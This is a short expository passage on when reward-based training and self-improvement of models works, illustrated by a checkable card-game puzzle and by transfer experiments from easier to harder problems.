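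Rewards make more sense when answers are easy to check but solutions are hard to write. In the card game, for example, a program can check any expression without knowing a solution, so reinforcement learning could use hard problems that nobody has solved. If people can check only easy problems, they can train a model on those and rely on transfer to harder ones, as in the experiments that went from four steps to eleven and from depth 9 to 14. Self-improvement can then use harder problems without checked answers, but only while the filter keeps enough correct solutions.
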